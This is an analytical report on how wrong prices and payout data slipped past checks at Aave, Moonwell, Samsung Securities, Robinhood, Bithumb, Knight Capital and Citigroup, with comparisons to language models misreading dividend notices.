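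This was the new automated agent's first update. Chaos Labs later replied that the cap had worked for about two years without affecting prices by mistake. But those two years had not included an update that combined a new agent with a reference rate more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how such an update would go. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility and planned a check that rejects any update with a cap too close to the current rate.

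Chaos Labs accepted responsibility but said in its reply that Aave's treasury would cover whatever the recoveries did not. One participant in the discussion supported the refunds but asked that the responsible firm repay the money, arguing that suppliers have no financial reason to test carefully if the treasury always pays for their mistakes. The custodians and depositories in Chainlink's pilots also left open who would pay for a supplier's mistakes.

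### The defences and what they cost

A feed can combine prices from several exchanges and use the median. If Dai trades at $1.00, $1.01 and $1.30 on three exchanges, the median is $1.01 and nobody loses any collateral. This works well for widely traded tokens but less well for a token that few people trade, because one wealthy buyer may be able to move its price on every exchange. A combined price can also differ from what a token fetches on the exchanges that borrowers can reach. Fechuky's *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves* attributes Moonwell's loss of October 2025 to such a gap, which let somebody borrow tokens that the feed undervalued and sell them for more. Moonwell's token holders voted to cover that loss from reserves.

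Averaging over time removes brief spikes. If Dai trades at $1.30 for one minute and at $1.00 for the other 29, its half-hour average is $1.01. But the average also lags behind a real crash. Suppose that ether drops from $2,000 to $1,400 and stays there. Ten minutes later, the half-hour average is

(20 × 2,000 + 10 × 1,400) / 30 = $1,800

and a protocol with an 80% limit would lend $1,440 against a token that sells for $1,400. Anyone could take the loan, abandon the collateral and keep the difference. A longer average gives better protection against spikes and leaves this gap open for longer.

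A deviation limit rejects a price that has moved too far from the last one. A 20% limit would have stopped both of Moonwell's wrong prices, $1.12 and $5.8 billion, but not Aave's 2.85% error. It would also reject the genuine crash to $1,400, so the contracts would keep lending against ether at $2,000, which is worse than using a lagging average. Somebody has to decide which large moves are real, and there is very little time to do that during a crash. Aave's cap avoids part of this problem by limiting only increases, but its settings can also be wrong.

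Borrowing caps limit how much of a token people can borrow in total. They work even if nobody knows the right price, because a protocol that lends out at most 500 ether cannot lose more than 500 ether in this way. But caps also block honest borrowers, so protocols tend to set them high in normal times. Aave's usual cap for wstETH on its main market was 180,000 tokens, worth over $400 million. A cap also doesn't protect existing borrowers when the feed undervalues their collateral, as happened at Moonwell.

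Only a pause in liquidations would have protected those borrowers. During a real crash, though, a pause leaves lenders with loans whose collateral is losing value. Some of Aave's users suggested an automatic pause whenever the cap pulls the rate down. Chaos Labs replied that the cap sometimes has to be below the reported rate to block a manipulated price, and that a pause could interfere with this. The objection is reasonable, but it applies mainly to a pause triggered by the cap alone. A rule could also require that independent prices support the higher rate before liquidations are paused.

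A pause also needs somebody who has the power to order it and can act quickly. The people monitoring Moonwell took four minutes to respond in February 2026, which is quick for people, but the previous November, somebody exploited a wrong price within 30 seconds. A person can limit the later losses from such an error, but preventing the first ones requires a check that runs before the contracts use the new price.

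### How far the comparison with language models goes

Signing a price feed or an extracted record does not prevent a later program from using the wrong unit. Oracle nodes can all correctly sign a ratio of 1.12, but the payment will still be wrong if the next program treats it as dollars. The same would happen if a model correctly read a dividend in pence and the number went into a field for pounds.

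The defences used for price feeds carry over less well to language model outputs, because most of them rely on having many prices. Ether trades on many exchanges, and the trades on one are at least partly independent evidence about the price on another. Information about a dividend often has a single source, the company's notice, and taking the median of three models' readings of that notice does not add another. A prediction market's outcome does have an imperfect second source, the traders' price.

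Averaging over time makes no sense for an amount that a company declares once. The equivalent of a deviation limit is to compare a dividend with the company's previous ones. That would flag €4.50 after years of payments near €0.45. It would also flag many correct records, since companies cut dividends, split their shares and pay special dividends. And it would miss a record date that is off by one day.

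But a false alarm does much less harm with a dividend than with a price feed. A lending protocol that stops to investigate during a crash may be left with loans that nobody will repay, whereas a custodian usually has several days to hold a suspicious dividend record, telephone the issuer and still pay on time. Dividend checks can therefore use limits that would be far too strict for a price feed, provided that the record reaches the check well before the payment date.

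## Wrong distribution data acted on automatically at Samsung Securities, Robinhood and Bithumb

A custodian can use those days only if something holds the record back before it changes anyone's account. At Samsung Securities, Robinhood and Bithumb, wrong data went straight into customers' balances, and some customers sold what they appeared to own before the firm could correct it. No language model was involved, but a model can make the same kinds of mistake, such as recording the wrong unit, and these systems would have processed them the same way.

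### Samsung Securities: won entered as shares

In April 2018, the South Korean brokerage Samsung Securities owed employees a dividend of 1,000 won (about $0.93) on each company share they held through an ownership plan. On 6 April, an employee entered 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won, and the system credited 2,812,950,000 shares to staff accounts. The shares were worth 111.9 trillion won (about $105 billion) at the previous day's closing price, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Securities Acknowledges Liability for 'Ghost Stock' Dividend Incident After 41 Months*.

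The total was the right number in the wrong unit. Dividing it by 1,000 gives 2,812,950 eligible shares, close to the 2.83 million that employees held at the end of March, according to The Investor. The correct payment was therefore 2,812,950,000 won, about $2.6 million. Anyone who compared the planned and actual totals without their units would have found a match.

The credited shares did not exist. They numbered more than 30 times the company's outstanding shares, according to DW's *Samsung Securities raided over share blunder*, so the company had fewer than 94 million shares outstanding.

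Several gaps let the entry through. Samsung Securities issued the dividend and, as broker, also kept the employees' accounts, so the entry apparently did not have to pass through another institution. The Korea Times (2021) reported that a court hearing investors' claims found the firm had no internal mechanism for monitoring its employee stock dividend system.

The reforms that South Korea's Financial Services Commission announced afterwards point to other gaps. *Measures to Improve Stock Trading System* (2018) required brokers to separate their systems for cash and stock dividends and cross-check share movements with the central depository. Brokers also had to compare their total balance of each stock with the sum of their customers' holdings every day. Previously, they checked only the total, which made errors in individual accounts hard to spot.

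The firm's account ledger first accepted the wrong unit, and its trading system then let employees sell the shares the ledger showed. The Korea Exchange rejected any single order for more than 5% of a company's listed shares, but this limit was too high to help because the average employee was credited with only about 1.5% of the company. That average is about 1.4 million shares, based on Aju Daily's count of 2,018 affected employees.

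After recognising the error, Samsung Securities took 37 minutes to halt trading in the shares and almost an hour to remove them from the accounts. Aju Daily reported that at least 16 employees sold shares during the 37 minutes. The Investor reported sales of about five million shares that day, while The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Securities Employees Who Sold 'Ghost Stocks' Receive Increased Fines* gives 13 sellers and 5.34 million shares, worth about 190 billion won. Samsung Securities' share price fell by as much as 11.7%.

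Samsung Securities could undo the error by deleting the shares from its ledger until someone sold them, and it did so with about 99.8% of them. A sale on the exchange was the first irreversible step, because the buyer had no part in the mistake. When one seller challenged a regulatory fine, a Seoul court held that the credited shares were not "meaningless numbers", since even an ordinary person could foresee that selling them might create a contract (The Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Imposing Fine on Samsung Securities Employee for 'Phantom Stock Sale'*).

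Korean share trades settle two business days later, so the buyers were due about five million real shares by then. Somebody had to buy or borrow them, and the seller in that case bought back the same number at a lower price. The delay also helped the firm, because sellers are not paid until settlement.

### The penalties and the reforms

The regulator barred Samsung Securities from serving new investors for six months, suspended its chief executive for three months and fined the company 144 million won, about $129,000 (The Korea Times, *Samsung Securities ordered to partially halt operations for 6 months*, 2018). The chief executive resigned the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung Securities CEO Resigns After $105 Billion Stock Blunder*. The Supreme Court later upheld criminal convictions of employees who had sold shares, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samsung Securities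 Employees Convicted by Supreme Court for 'Ghost Stock' Sales*.

The fine was small compared with the other costs. The firm spent about 9.5 billion won compensating investors. Some investors also sued, and courts awarded them half of their losses. The largest known award went to the National Pension Service, which sought 29.9 billion won and received about 1.86 billion, according to The Investor's *Supreme Court holds securities firm liable for investor losses*.

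Some of the regulator's remedies would not have stopped this error. The regulator proposed capping each manual deposit or withdrawal, for example at 5% of a company's shares or at 6 billion won. If the 5% cap applied to each account separately, the average employee's deposit, 1.5% of the company's shares, would have passed. The 6 billion won cap would have blocked it, because those shares were worth about 55 billion won. The daily comparison of balances happens before the market opens, so it cannot catch an entry made during trading hours. The regulator therefore also required real-time monitoring and an "emergency button" to halt erroneous trades by a broker's own staff.

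Samsung Securities probably had weaknesses beyond its dividend system. It reviewed all its procedures with the accounting firm KPMG and identified 441 that were open to risk (Samsung Securities' *Internal Control*). It had revised 396 of them by December 2019.

### Robinhood's reverse split

Cosmos Health, a US healthcare company, carried out a one-for-25 reverse split on 16 December 2022, combining every 25 shares into one worth about 25 times as much. A holder of 2,500 shares should have had 100 afterwards. The company had announced the split only hours earlier, according to The Deep Dive's *Robinhood Loses $57 Million On "Processing Error"*.

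The US brokerage Robinhood processed the split wrongly, and customers sold shares they did not have. Robinhood's chief financial officer, Jason Warnick, said a "processing error" had caused the firm to sell shares short, which means selling shares it did not own and had to obtain in time to deliver. He said the firm lost $57 million because the price rose while it was buying the shares back (Fortune, 2023).

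The likely cause is that customers' accounts kept their old share counts after the market had moved to the new price. A customer with 2,500 old shares could then have sold 2,400 too many. If so, the incorrect field was the account's share count, and the trading system was the first to rely on it.

Again, the first irreversible step was a sale to an outside buyer. Robinhood detected the error quickly, but it already had to deliver the shares. According to The Deep Dive, the price reached $23.84 that day. At that price, buying back almost 2.4 million shares would cost $57 million. Robinhood must have sold more shares than that to lose $57 million, because the sales brought in some money.

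Robinhood's loss exceeded the value of Cosmos Health, which The Deep Dive put at $53 million. Because the company was so small, Robinhood's own purchases probably helped push the share price up. The shares then fell to $3.85 in after-hours trading, so Robinhood would have lost much less by waiting to buy. But it could not have known the price would fall, and waiting would have increased its losses if the price had kept rising.

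Comparing totals would probably have prevented the sales. After a one-for-25 reverse split, customers who together held 10 million shares should hold about 400,000 (the exact number depends on how the company treats fractional shares). A broker can suspend trading in the stock until its ledger shows the right total. Customers would dislike being unable to trade while the price was moving, but a short suspension would have cost Robinhood far less than $57 million.

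A language model could cause a larger error by reversing the ratio in the notice. If it recorded 25 new shares for each old one, a holder of 100 shares would have 2,500 instead of four, 625 times the correct number. The comparison would catch this only if the expected total came from another source, such as the depository's record of the broker's position.

### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoin

At about 19:00 on 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb paid a promotional reward in bitcoin rather than won, the same kind of unit error that Samsung Securities had made. It had planned to give 249 customers a total of 620,000 won, or about $420. Instead, it credited 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion, to 695 users, according to *Bithumb's Payout Error* (Miller, 2026).

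Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoin, Financial News (2026) reported, so it had credited about 15 times as many as it held. Its ledger could show coins it did not hold because trades between customers change only the company's own records. Coins move on the blockchain only when they leave the exchange. Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026) described this "book-entry" structure as a blind spot.

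Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary inquiry that an upgrade of the operating system had left out the existing requirement for several people to approve a payment. He also admitted that the company had failed to separate the account for event payouts when it designed the system. If the payout had drawn on an account holding only the promotion's 620,000 won, it would have failed because the account contained no bitcoin.

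The ledger was the first system to accept the wrong unit, and recipients could then sell the coins to other customers. The price of bitcoin on the exchange fell sharply. *Bithumb Announces Full Compensation Plan for Overpayment Incident* (Miller, 2026) reports that Bithumb detected the error within 20 minutes and halted trading and withdrawals. Bithumb controlled the accounts of both buyers and sellers until money or coins left the exchange, so a withdrawal was the first step it could not reverse by itself. Most of the 620,000 coins did not exist and could not have been withdrawn, but a recipient could have withdrawn real coins that Bithumb held for other customers.

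Bithumb recovered nearly all the bitcoin it had credited by mistake. By April, it was taking legal action over seven bitcoin, about 0.001% of the amount credited, worth roughly $460,000 at the price on the day of the error. Bithumb had promised to compensate customers whose own sales suffered from the price drop. It reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), according to Lee (2026), in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

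### What the Korean regulators found

After the error, the authorities inspected the country's five main exchanges. Three of them compared their ledgers with the coins in their wallets only once a day, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The exchanges had no adequate "kill switches" to halt trading if the ledgers and wallets differed greatly, and most had weak controls on payments that staff entered by hand, such as rewards.

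The commission announced that exchanges would have to compare ledgers with wallets every five minutes and automatically stop trading after a large mismatch. For manual payouts, software would have to block any transaction that did not match the planned unit and quantity, a third party would have to cross-check the entry, and larger payments would need more approvals. The authorities planned to finish the rule changes in April and have the five-minute system running by May.

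The five-minute comparison would limit the damage from a wrong credit but might not prevent the first sales. A borrower responded to one of Moonwell's wrong prices within 30 seconds. The check on unit and quantity is more valuable because it runs before the credit reaches an account.

South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service also found deficiencies in Bithumb's internal controls, but penalties were still pending in September. The panel that decides on them had postponed its meetings, possibly until 2027, according to Hong's (2026) ZDNet Korea report, *FIU 제재심 멈췄다…가상자산 거래소 '사업자 갱신' 해 넘기나*.

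### Which total to compare

Comparing a distribution with the total that exists would have stopped the payment at Samsung Securities but not the one at Bithumb, because 620,000 bitcoin is about 3% of the 21 million that can ever exist. Whether the check works depends on which total the software uses.

| Compare the payout with | Samsung Securities | Bithumb |
|---|---|---|
| The planned number, without its unit | Passes (2,812,950,000 in both cases) | Passes (620,000 in both cases) |
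| Everything that exists or can exist | Stops it (over 30 times the shares outstanding) | Passes (3% of all possible bitcoin) |
| What the firm has available to distribute | Stops it (no new shares) | Stops it (15 times its bitcoin) |
| The planned number with its unit | Stops it (won, not shares) | Stops it (won, not bitcoin) |

Even comparing a payout with the firm's holdings misses smaller errors. If Bithumb had planned to give away 40,000 won, the same error would have credited 40,000 bitcoin, worth about $2.6 billion. The payout would have passed the check because Bithumb held 42,000 bitcoin. Keeping promotional funds in a separate account prevents such payouts.

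Comparing the payout with the plan catches a unit error of any size, but only if the plan does not come from the same faulty record. If a model reads a cash dividend of 1,000 won as a dividend of 1,000 shares, the payment software may not flag the unit, because companies do pay dividends in shares. The number of shares the issuer has registered with the depository is a better check, because misreading the notice cannot change it.

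### Why some firms recovered more than others

Bithumb was best able to contain its error because it controlled the ledger, the market where recipients could sell, and withdrawals. It kept most of the wrong credits within its own system by stopping all activity. Samsung Securities and Robinhood controlled their customers' accounts, but those customers sold to outsiders on public exchanges. Both firms could correct their own ledgers, but the outsiders still had a right to receive the shares.

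Robinhood's loss was large because it had to buy shares in a small company while their price was rising. At Samsung Securities, the sales had pushed the price down, and the roughly five million shares sold were only 5% to 6% of the company. Replacing shares is therefore likely to cost more when an error affects a thinly traded stock.

Samsung Securities also benefited from its employees' restraint. More than 99% of the recipients did not sell during the 37 minutes, although the trading system would have let them try. Kim Ki-sik, then head of the Financial Supervisory Service, condemned the "moral hazard" among staff but called the incident "a problem in the system", Aju Daily reported. Kim was right not to blame only the sellers, because a firm cannot rely on thousands of people not to sell a windfall.

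The percentage a firm recovers is a poor measure of the harm. Samsung Securities took back about 99.8% of the shares, but they had never existed. Its costs came from the other 0.2%, which were sold, and from the effect of those sales on the price. Investors who had received no false shares lost money when they sold at the lower price, and deleting the remaining false shares did not compensate them.

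Firms also differ in how large a loss they can survive. Robinhood absorbed its $57 million loss, but Hanmaek Investment & Securities, a smaller South Korean broker, went bankrupt after losing about 46.2 billion won in 2013 through an input error in its automated options trading, according to The Investor.

South Korea may give customers of cryptocurrency exchanges a stronger claim than Samsung Securities' investors had. Two days after the Bithumb error, the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) announced that pending legislation would make exchanges strictly liable for users' losses from errors in their data processing systems, so customers would not have to prove that the exchange had been careless. An exchange that let a language model fill in its payout records would probably have to pay for the model's mistakes,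 even if it had bought the model from another company.

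## Errors that passed warnings and human approval at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Bithumb's chief executive blamed its error partly on a missing approval step, but such a step does not always catch errors. At the US bank Citigroup, people confirmed three very large errors between 2020 and 2024 before anyone noticed them. At the US broker Knight Capital, staff received 97 emails about a software fault shortly before it cost the firm over $460 million. None of these cases involved a language model, but a firm that let a model write its payment records would probably rely on the same kinds of warnings and checks.

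### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2011 and 2012, Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the US regulator's case against Knight, describes how an update to this router went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

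The update prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August 2012. Knight intended the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check.

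Power Peg had also become defective. It originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which could then no longer detect when an order was complete.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. But on the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, the defective code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

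Another part of Knight's software had recognised that the customers' orders were complete. It did not pass this information to the router.

### The warnings Knight's staff received

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system at Knight to start sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the fault afterwards.

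The emails' significance was probably less obvious that morning than it is in hindsight, because they referred to a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and some recipients may never have heard of it. The SEC still concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by monitoring these messages. That seems right, because an error message about an abandoned function is a good reason to check what is running.

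When the market opened, senior staff also noticed large positions from the unwanted trades building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was also not connected to the router. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in total. At a steady rate, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute.

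Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this caused the flag to start Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's technicians had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### What the Market Access Rule required

The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010 to address this kind of risk. The rule requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with a clearly wrong price or size. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

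Knight had controls at earlier stages, but the SEC found too few in the router, the last system before the market. Knight did not compare the orders that left the router with those that entered it. This comparison would have revealed the problem as soon as the first completed order led to more trades. Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. Its price limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as the 212.

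Knight's reviews had missed these gaps because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An error in October 2011 could have prompted that question. A trading desk accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

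The annual certification was also defective. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required certification that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certifications with a similar error. Like the foreclosure affidavits at Ally Financial, these signatures were poor evidence of what the signers had checked.

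Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss from the error.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Knight's staff ignored messages that nobody had designed as warnings. Citigroup's order system did have warnings, and a trader dismissed them.

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool that could have calculated the individual orders was unavailable, so the trader used the main order system directly, which accepted either a value in dollars or a number of units of a share index. The trader entered the right number in the wrong unit, as also happened at Samsung Securities and Bithumb, by typing 58 million into the field for index units, each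 worth more than $7,600. The system created a basket of sell orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to *Final Notice* (2024), the UK Financial Conduct Authority's decision on the case.

The trader did check the basket's value, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

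This check could not have found the error, because it only returned the number the trader had typed. Reconciling a dividend payment with the record that produced it has the same weakness.

### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56, the system displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with 18 visible at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft blocks with one click, and overrode them without scrolling through the list.

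The most relevant warning was a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. The system could not calculate the basket's value because of the missing market data, so the warning appeared only as a message that the value could not be found. It was at the bottom of the list.

This window's poor design cannot fully explain the error. A second window then asked for final confirmation and correctly showed, without scrolling, that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", even though this was more than 3,000 times the amount they meant to sell.

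Habit probably contributed to traders overriding the warnings. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, a trader told Citigroup that the warning window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders who often see the warning on correct orders have little reason to think it signals a mistake. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate.

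### What the hard limits stopped

The FCA's figures account for the whole basket.

| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard limits in the order system blocked them | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during trading | $163 billion |
| They were still available to trade when the trader cancelled the basket | $24.6 billion |
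| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the basket after a person had approved as much of it as the system allowed. Citigroup still sold shares worth 24 times what the trader had intended to sell, and lost $48 million. A major European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

The hard limits in the order system applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The basket contained hundreds of orders, so its total could be very large without any single order exceeding the limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added it there 11 days after the incident and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

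A limit of $4 billion would still miss many serious errors. An order meant to be worth $58 million could pass at almost 70 times its intended size. If the trader had typed one extra zero, creating a basket of $580 million, only the soft blocks would have applied.

Limits can also become less effective over time. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it in the next two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the orders.

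A software change can disable a control without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a check that another system already performed. A bug caused this change to also disable a separate control against duplicate orders. In May, the system generated more than a million orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed first because the disabled control could not alert Citigroup's staff.

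### How the trader found the error

The algorithm that carried out the basket order happened to limit the damage because it spread the sales over the rest of the day to match normal trading volumes. After 14 minutes, only a small part of the basket had sold.

During those minutes, the people responsible for monitoring did not identify the error. The usual monitoring desk had staff on leave and had handed its duties to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. That desk did not escalate the 284 alerts it received about unusually large orders. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market, and it called Citigroup's traders and checked the news to find the cause. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. The team emailed the monitoring desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

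The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while using a separate risk system to check a colleague's entry. The client's trade should have produced a positive exposure of $1.075 billion, but the system showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket about three minutes later.

The same trader missed the error on the order screen but recognised it within minutes in another system. The main difference was probably that the trader could compare the second system's figure with the one expected from the client's trade.

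The FCA fined Citigroup's broker-dealer about £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it about £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA (2024) said the firm did not dispute its findings. The PRA's fine covered weaknesses in the firm's controls from April 2018 to May 2022, so the combined £61.6 million was not only for the basket error.

### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

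One trader could confirm the basket order alone, but requiring more approvers might not have caught the error. Two years earlier, three people had approved a payment at Citibank, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary, and all had missed the error in it.

Citibank administered a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, it intended to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan three years early. The trial judge's ruling, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021), describes in detail how this happened.

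A few of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in another one. The easiest way to process this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter a full repayment of the loan. The lenders would receive the interest, while the principal would go to a "wash account" inside the bank. But Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND, and enter the wash account's number beside each one, but they did this only for PRINCIPAL.

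The labels made this an easy mistake, since "principal" described the money staff wanted to keep in the bank. Citibank's manual did include the instruction to complete all three fields.

Citibank's "six-eye" approval procedure required three people to review such a payment. One employee entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three wrongly believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough. The manager wrote in the approval email that the principal was "going to wash".

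The second and third reviews gave almost no extra protection because the reviewers shared the same false belief about how Flexcube worked. A fourth reviewer who had learned the same rule would presumably have approved the payment too. Kota's models had a similar weakness when they all used the same inadequate sources.

Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount. It did not help, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank and the checker would have seen the same message for a correct payment. A warning that showed about $900 million might well have stopped the payment, although the trader in 2022 confirmed $196 billion.

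After the transfer, an employee sent the checker screenshots that listed both the $7.8 million and the $894 million as paid. The employee assumed that the larger sum had gone to the wash account.

Citibank had two other figures that did not depend on the three boxes: the amount Revlon had sent, which covered only the interest, and the interest amount in the notice Citibank had sent each lender. One lender's notice listed $29,544.59, but the lender received $3,411,436.99. Software that compared the outgoing payments with either figure would have found the error before any money left. DTC has a comparable safeguard, since it waits to receive the funds for a dividend before paying it.

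The checker found the error at about 9:00 the next morning, during a routine comparison of expected and actual payments. Staff first suspected a technical fault, and Citibank began asking the lenders to return the money at about 2:25 p.m.

### Whether the lenders could keep the money

Investment managers for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, representing 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so returning the money would have left their clients with a claim worth perhaps $100 million to $150 million.

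The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, as Park (2022), one of the appeal judges, noted. New York law has an exception, called "discharge for value", that lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment if it pays off a genuine debt, the creditor did nothing misleading to obtain it, and the creditor had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court adopted this exception for bank transfers in 1991 in *Banque Worms*, partly so that creditors could treat such payments as final.

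In February 2021, Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. He found that they had reasonably believed the repayment was intentional, because the payments matched the outstanding principal and interest to the penny and apparently no bank had made a mistake of this size or nature before. He also indicated that he might have ruled differently without the *Banque Worms* precedent.

The appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) gives two independent reasons. The first is that the lenders had enough information to suspect a mistake:

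- Citibank had not sent the advance notice that the loan agreement required for an early repayment.
- Revlon appeared to be insolvent and unable to raise nearly $1 billion.
- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt for far less than its face value.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors that was intended to prevent this loan from falling due early.

The court held that a prudent investor with money at risk would have phoned Citibank and discovered the mistake. The lenders' honest belief that the payment was genuine did not matter. The court also held that *Banque Worms* protects only creditors entitled to the money when they receive it, and this loan was not due until 2023.

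The appeals court's view of the evidence is more convincing. An exact match with the debt shows that the sender's software calculated the full balance, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to pay it. Furman's argument that such a mistake was almost inconceivable is also weaker than it seems. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) reports that research for a brief to the appeals court identified five publicly reported mistaken transfers since 2014, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

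Under these rules, an investor who received a dividend of €4.50 instead of €0.45 could not use the exception to keep the extra €4.05, because nobody owed it. A mistaken bond repayment could be harder to recover. Suppose a bond is due and a model wrongly records that the issuer has sent the money. If the paying agent then pays bondholders from its own funds, and they have no reason to suspect a mistake, New York law might let them keep the payment. The agent would then have to recover its money from the issuer, which might be insolvent. Even though the law favored Citibank, it waited more than two years for the decision that the lenders were not entitled to keep the money.

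### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup's largest error by amount caused the least harm. Public accounts of it come from press reports based on internal documents and unnamed sources, so the evidence is weaker than for the other cases.

In March 2024, a sanctions check blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), republished from the Financial Times, technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

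A second employee checked the transaction and also missed the error. Citigroup processed it the next day, in April, and credited the customer with $81 trillion. A third employee caught the mistake 90 minutes after it posted (Fortune, 2025). Quartz reported that this employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit a few hours later, and no money left the bank.

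Finextra reported that the payment would have failed anyway because of its size. The US stock market was worth only $62 trillion at the end of 2024. But the bank's ledger had accepted the credit, so whatever would have stopped the payment did not keep the wrong entry out of the customer's account. A credit of $81 million would have been almost 300,000 times too large, but its size alone would not have made it impossible to pay.

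Both the backup screen and Flexcube defaulted to the wrong result. An employee who forgot to delete the zeros created an enormous credit, and one who left two boxes blank sent the principal out of the bank. If Flexcube had kept money inside the bank by default, the same oversight would probably have caused a late payment instead.

### What people caught and what the limits caught

In all three Citigroup cases, the people who approved the transaction missed the error, and someone caught it later by looking at a different record.

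| Error | Review before the transaction | Automatic limits | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | No second technician checked the update | None stopped the router | They saw positions building up at the open, but trading continued for about 45 minutes |
| Citigroup basket, 2022 | The trader confirmed it twice | Blocked or suspended about 94% | The trader saw an unexpected exposure after 11 minutes |
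| Revlon payment, 2020 | Three people approved it | None stopped the payment | The checker compared expected and actual payments the next morning |
| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Two people missed it | None stopped the credit, though the payment would have failed | A third employee noticed account balances after 90 minutes |

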